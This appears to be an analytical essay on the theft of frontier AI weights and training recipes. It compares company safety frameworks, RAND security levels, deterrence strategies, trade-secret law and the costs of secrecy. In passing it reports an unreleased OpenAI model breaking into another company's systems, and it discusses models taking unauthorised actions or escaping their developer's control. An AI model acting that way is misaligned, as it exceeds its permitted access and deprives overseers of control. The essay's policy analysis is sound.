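A stolen recipe might pass on more capability than distillation does. If distillation explains Kimi K3's weakness in hacking, as The Decoder suggests, a rival that trained a model with the original methods might not share that weakness. But training takes months and a great many chips, and defenders could use that time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders can prepare, and recipe theft would shorten that window.

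### A state passes on or loses a stolen model

A state that steals weights is more likely to lose them by accident than to give them to a friendly armed group, which it could help more safely in other ways. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected that any weapons a superintelligent model invented would spread rapidly to dozens of rogue states. (Superintelligence usually means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work.)

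An accidental leak can happen only if a state steals the weights and then guards its copy badly. Copies tend to multiply, because an intelligence agency may share the model with military laboratories and contractors. If each of five sites had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98^5). The original developer would have no say in how any of the sites protected the file.

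After the Soviet Union collapsed, enriched uranium and chemical weapons were left unsecured in Russia until an American programme helped contain them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses this example to argue that the United States should encourage China to keep track of its AI chips. The example applies less well to model weights, because an inspector can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, while someone who copies a file leaves the original in place.

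A closer precedent comes from hacking. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools widely attributed to the NSA. Within a month, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that the United States later blamed on North Korea. Even a highly capable intelligence agency can lose a digital weapon, and others can quickly use it.

No state is publicly known to have stolen an AI model, so there is also no publicly known case of a model leaking after such a theft.

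### A smaller lead leaves less time for safety

Theft can also make an accident more likely. *Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one to two months would leave none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would divert money from safety research, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research, and encourage secrecy.

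The harm in this case would come from a developer losing control of its own AI. That is neither a competitive loss nor deliberate misuse, so the two categories don't cover it. Stolen weights or stolen knowledge could contribute, since both can shrink a lead.

The argument depends on whether the leader would have used its lead for safety work. A company that planned to release its next model as soon as possible loses no safety work when a rival catches up. The extra time also helps only if researchers know what to do with it. The measured gap between American and Chinese models is already only months, so theft cannot erase a lead of one or two years unless American developers are much further ahead in private.

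In theory, companies in a close race are likely to cut corners on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom in which companies reduce their spending on safety until winning is barely worthwhile. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this danger with that of the first atomic test. Before the test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

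The experimental evidence is more ambiguous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely, and the unsafe choice could help them catch up. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A theft that helped a lagging developer catch up might therefore make that developer more careful, while putting the leader under pressure. But players also responded to what their opponent had just done, so if the leader reacted to a theft by taking less care over safety, its rival might do the same. How far this applies to companies with billions of dollars at stake is unknown.

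No developer is publicly known to have dropped a safety test because a rival stole its work, but there is evidence of the political pressure. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors, according to the 2026 paper on the triple risk. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that opponents of a voluntary slowdown raised the same concern about China in September, after industry leaders spoke of the need to slow down. A confirmed theft would presumably strengthen their case.

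### The case for letting knowledge spread

Some people think leaks could reduce these dangers. *Hot Take*, a forum post, compares two extreme worlds. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, so hardly anyone would fund the training. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Better security moves the real world towards the second extreme.

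The post describes the evidence as confusing, because OpenAI had just raised $40 billion even though security was already weak. Investors were probably not deterred because a thief who takes a model does not get the developer's chips, customers or next model. The developer can still earn a great deal from a lead of a few months, so leaks would probably have to be far worse to discourage investment. The post does not cover misuse, and it acknowledges that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about that.

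Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about racing. A country with a large lead can slow down without falling behind, and stronger security makes the lead larger in practice because a rival is less likely to steal it. A government that thinks a rival could steal its six-month lead has to act as if it had none. The two arguments concern different people, and fear of theft could discourage investors, who care about profit, while alarming governments, which care about falling behind. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says a larger lead would "probably" reduce racing. But investors have kept investing despite weak security, so its account fits the evidence better.

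Concentration of power is a more serious objection. If one project had far better AI than anyone else and kept it secret, its leaders might be able to seize control of a country. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that merging all Western projects into one would do more harm than good. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* warns that a secretive project would bring in few outside experts, and that leaders who wanted power for themselves might recruit the president to their plan.

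Theft is a poor remedy for concentrated power, however. A spy usually delivers a model or recipe to one government or company, which also keeps it secret. Two secretive organisations then hold the power instead of one, and the public gains nothing. Only publication spreads the technology widely, but it also makes it available to terrorists.

Other ways to limit a developer's power include having several competing developers and letting other companies adapt and sell a project's models. Forethought suggests market arrangements of this kind but doubts that rules alone would restrain a single dominant project. A developer can also protect its weights and recipe while telling outsiders what its models can do and how it tested them.

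The balance also depends on which method leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast techniques that improve medical reasoning with techniques that make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. Leaking the medical techniques could do good. Many methods improve AI in general, and they note that the case for spreading those may change as AI gains new abilities.

### Rogue users and rival states

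Another objection is that theft is dangerous, but developers should worry more about terrorists than about rival states, because states can be deterred. A government has data centres, cities and an economy to lose, while a terrorist group may have nothing that anyone can usefully threaten.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. They want to constrain what states intend to do and what terrorists are able to do. For states, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Under it, each country holds back from seeking overwhelming power through AI because its rivals threaten to disable any project that tries, starting with covert sabotage and moving up to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres.

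To counter terrorists, they recommend controlling chips, putting safeguards on models and having enough security to keep out well-funded terrorist groups and insiders who might leak a model on principle. They call security that could stop a superpower "implausible", arguing that it could take years of extreme effort and would drive away many of the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. They also consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than the public release of weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

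If the reviews that Faisal describes are right, OpenAI and Anthropic are already close to the level of security that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. Protection against states would then depend largely on deterrence, which has several weaknesses here.

The threatened sabotage is meant to stop a bid for dominance, but a state can steal a great deal without making one. The strategy also relies on spying, since countries must know what their rivals are building to decide whether to disable it. Its example escalation ladder lists weight theft among the covert measures a state might take against a rival. Deterrence could therefore work as planned while the theft of weights and recipes continued.

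Punishing an attack also requires knowing who carried it out. Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be bolder if they expect to remain unidentified.

Threats also cannot prevent every accident. A government that fears retaliation has good reason to guard a stolen model, but it may still lose the model. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would be even harder to deter, because, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out, deterrence requires an opponent that weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment.

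The greatest difficulty is that the risks from rival states and rogue users are linked. If publication is the worst outcome, a recipe stolen by a company that publishes its models could help terrorists more than anything they could steal themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly allow for this, since they want developers to protect research ideas as well as weights, and they propose an international agreement against publishing models as capable as expert virologists. Such an agreement would stop terrorists from downloading a model that capable built with a stolen recipe, but it would need China's support, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

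## Do safety policies and laws protect what each attacker wants?

Hendrycks and his co-authors want developers to guard research ideas as well as weights, but leading developers' own rules deal mainly with weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities a model might gain and the precautions to take if it does.

### Thieves in the company frameworks

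The three policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Anthropic and Google use RAND's five security levels for weights, each of which corresponds to a level on RAND's scale of attackers. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3), and level 4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies (OC4).

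| Developer and ability of the model | Security called for | Attackers in view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic weight theft | Individuals and fairly small teams |
| Anthropic: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Roughly level 4 | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups |
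| Anthropic: automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields such as AI | Roughly level 4 | Anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states |
| Google: enables severe harm through weapons, hacking or manipulation | Level 2+ | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Google: substantially speeds up AI progress | Level 3 | Those at RAND's OC3 |
| Google: fully automates the work of AI research teams | Level 4 | Those at RAND's OC4 |
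| OpenAI: "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | One "High" standard | External and internal adversaries |
| OpenAI: "Critical" ability in the same areas | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate controls | Not named |

Google comes closest to the split one might expect, with protection against non-state thieves at misuse thresholds and against states at AI-research thresholds. Its level 2+ adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to RAND's level 2. Google considers that enough for biological and chemical weapons because the people a model would help most are unlikely to manage an OC3 theft. This reasoning assumes that the thief is also the user. An activist or a gang could steal the weights and publish them, and Google warns that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging.

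Google accepts that states might want a model that is very good at hacking. It still recommends only security level 2+, because it expects automated defences to limit the harm and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. This argument applies better to criminals than to intelligence agencies, which could keep the flaws they found secret for years.

Google calls for only level 3 security for a model that speeds up AI progress, partly because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights alone worth less to a thief. Google reserves level 4 for full automation, when anyone with enough computing power could quickly build much more capable models.

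Anthropic departs from the expected pattern by recommending roughly level 4 against misuse by a weapons programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. At its highest threshold, it wants developers to show that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. But a state that made the theft one of its few top priorities would be an OC5 attacker, and keeping it out would take level 5.

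These are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Its own plan for automated research includes ambitious projects to improve security and a log of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of threats. Google similarly may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers give comparable models. According to the security reviews Faisal describes, Anthropic was at or just below level 3 in December. A model past either of Anthropic's two level 4 thresholds would therefore have less protection than the company recommends.

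In May 2025 Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop. It still promises to maintain or improve the standard's protections. It justified the exclusion by arguing that the biological danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, which gets round a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft was. It added that few employees could steal the weights. But a single employee who published them would give many people an unguarded model.

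OpenAI does not rank attackers. Its High standard lists established security practices, such as multi-factor authentication, limited access and outside audits, and applies them equally to biology, hacking and AI research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

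The existing thresholds were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model could cause severe harm, either through malicious users or by taking unauthorised actions itself. It does not list theft separately, although a thief who ran a stolen copy would escape the filters and monitoring that OpenAI strengthened against malicious users. OpenAI did take steps against theft, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights.

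### Where recipes appear

One company's safety plans do mention training methods. In October 2024, Anthropic described clearance levels and permissions for each role that would restrict employees' access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings that govern a training run). The plans also include monitoring of access to weights and "high value IP". They were explicitly non-binding and are still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

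Anthropic's 2026 policy allows the company to remove training methods from its published risk reports to protect intellectual property, but it doesn't set any level of protection against their theft. Google defines its security measures as protection against the theft or unauthorised modification of weights.

A rule about weights can also protect the training recipe if it leads a developer to screen its staff, secure their laptops and watch for unusual downloads. But a developer can meet a standard for weights by moving them to a few well-guarded servers, which wouldn't protect the training code on hundreds of laptops.

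### Safety laws and trade-secret law

California and the European Union have also focused on weights. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they stop insiders and outsiders from altering or taking unreleased weights. The law does not set a security level or distinguish criminals from states. Developers may omit trade secrets from what they publish.

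Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including insiders and non-state outside groups. The code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than one people can already download, which in effect applies the idea of marginal value.

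OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules, so the document suggests how one developer interprets them. It names model weights, training data and customer data as examples of critical assets, but not training methods. The protections for unreleased weights include encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access. OpenAI also screens staff and monitors its systems for unusual activity, which could help it catch someone taking a recipe.

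American trade-secret law explicitly covers training recipes. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 protects methods, techniques, processes, programs and code, in whatever form the owner keeps them. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable partly because others don't know it. Weights can meet the same test. A thief faces up to ten years in prison, or fifteen for economic espionage. Since 2016, owners have also been able to sue in federal court.

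Broadly, then, safety rules cover weights and leave recipes to commercial law. The main exceptions are that commercial law also covers weights, and that Anthropic's 2024 plans treated training methods as something a safety policy should protect. The requirement to take reasonable measures also gives every developer a legal reason to guard its recipe, since a developer that fails to do so may lose its case.

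Trade-secret protection, however, depends on what a secret is worth to its owner, not on how dangerous it is. A method that cuts training costs by 5 per cent clearly has commercial value, while one that makes a free model better at helping with biological weapons may have none, although its release could do far more harm. The law also permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, so it cannot keep a dangerous idea secret for long.

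These rules work better against some attackers than others. Criminals and terrorists mainly want weights, which the safety frameworks protect. Competitors want recipes, and courts can threaten their money and business interests, although Ding's short sentence and xAI's failed suit against OpenAI show how limited that threat can be. A foreign intelligence agency may want both and has little to fear from an American court. The stronger recommendations from Google and Anthropic would help keep the agency from stealing weights, but neither company's framework calls for similar protection of recipes.

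### Why a recipe is harder to guard

One reason for the difference is that weights are easier to guard because they are much larger. In his security forecast for AI 2027, Dean compares algorithmic secrets of about 1 kilobyte (KB) with weights of about 2 terabytes (TB). He says the weights are about a million times larger, but 2 TB is two billion times 1 KB. A kilobyte holds around 170 words, which a person could read aloud in about a minute. A ratio of a million would fit a recipe of 2 megabytes (MB), or roughly 50,000 lines of code at 40 characters a line.

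Size matters because a developer can limit how fast data leaves its network. The table assumes a limit of 1 MB a second.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time to copy it out |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of a method | 1 KB | A thousandth of a second |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 MB | 2 seconds |
| The files that TeamPCP offered as Mistral's | 5 GB | 83 minutes |
| A large model's weights | 2 TB | 23 days |

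A security team has a good chance of noticing a transfer that takes 23 days, but almost no chance of spotting a two-second transfer by its size alone. Limits on network traffic also can't stop people from passing on information in conversation.

Employees also need different kinds of access to weights and recipes. Thousands of people can use a model without being able to copy it, and Anthropic planned to give its researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. But researchers cannot improve a training method without knowing what it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid matching particular defences to particular kinds of recipe, because the same method may exist in several forms and a thief could steal a copy other than the protected one.

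Employees can also accidentally give away a secret in a conference talk or a casual conversation. Suppose 2,000 people know a method, roughly the number in Dean's forecast. If each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 86 per cent (1 − 0.999^2000). If only 100 people know it, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

This is the argument for compartmentalisation, which means giving employees only the information they need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle of their scheme. It limits the damage from a leak more than the number of leaks. If the developer divided its secrets among 20 groups of 100 people, the chance of a leak somewhere in the company would still be 86 per cent, but a typical leak would reveal only one group's secrets. The company would still need a few people who understood the whole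 recipe, and a spy would target them.

### RAND's separate levels for weights and insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give recipes their own five security levels, based on the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. They intend the scheme for working out what it would take to protect a given method from a given attacker, and leave companies to decide which methods are worth protecting.

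| Level for recipes | What it involves | Effect on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and established industry practice | Very little |
| 3 | Formal classification of data, a programme against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers | Substantial, but compatible with ordinary corporate life |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to change how the organisation works; may require government help |

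A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its recipes. In RAND's example, a developer aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its recipes, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. An intelligence agency's standard operation should then fail to steal the weights, but a criminal syndicate might be able to steal the recipes.

That choice makes sense for a developer worried mainly about terrorists, who could do almost nothing with the recipe. It makes much less sense if the likely thief would sell the recipe to a rival that publishes its models.

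Protecting recipes at level 4 and weights at only level 2 does not fit RAND's scheme. To protect a method, a developer must first give the models that use it an appropriate level of security, because the weights may reveal how it works. A developer that wants strong protection for recipes therefore has to pay for it on top of protecting the weights.

### What secrecy costs

The case for guarding recipes is strongest at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most organisations that handle sensitive methods could put levels 1 and 2 in place quickly, and that leading developers may already meet many of the requirements. They also advise companies that may need level 4 or 5 to start planning now, because secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange.

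The burden of security rises steeply after level 3, and more so for recipes than for weights. Guards can concentrate on a weights file in one place, but to protect knowledge that people use every day, a company has to restrict whom its researchers talk to, what they read and where they travel. Two teams might then run the same failed experiment because neither knew about the other's. Some researchers might also leave, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

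Even a developer that cares only about its lead has to weigh this loss. If the restrictions slowed its research by 10 per cent, it would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. They would help it stay ahead only if they kept rivals from gaining more than that through theft. The restrictions could be well worth the delay if the developer's secrets were about to leak to a well-equipped competitor. But if its rivals were likely to discover the same methods within weeks, the developer would gain very little by slowing itself down.

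Some methods aren't worth hiding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can easily notice some innovations, such as the idea of a reasoning model, from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. Strict secrecy is easiest to justify for methods that are hard to infer, useful across many models and unlikely to occur to anyone else soon.

Secrecy can also hold back safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models more useful and made them behave more as their developers intended. If its inventors had kept it secret to gain a competitive advantage, other companies might have released models that were harder to control. A policy that keeps every valuable method secret would withhold some that make everyone's models safer. Developers would struggle to publish only the safety methods, because the same technique often makes models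 both safer and more useful.

Outsiders also cannot assess a risk if a company withholds the evidence. Anthropic used to require that all staff with regular clearance see its full risk reports. Since July 2026, it has promised the full text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the others, because some of the information is sensitive enough to need tighter control.

Anthropic's policy also lets it keep secrets while accepting some oversight. If the company removes something from a public report, it must disclose that it has done so. If the report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research, and the cuts prevent readers from judging the risk, at least one outside organisation must review a nearly complete version. The reviewers then publish their opinion of the risk and the cuts, but are not allowed to reveal details such as the model's architecture,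 size or cost. Other researchers therefore cannot check the reviewers' conclusions against the missing evidence.
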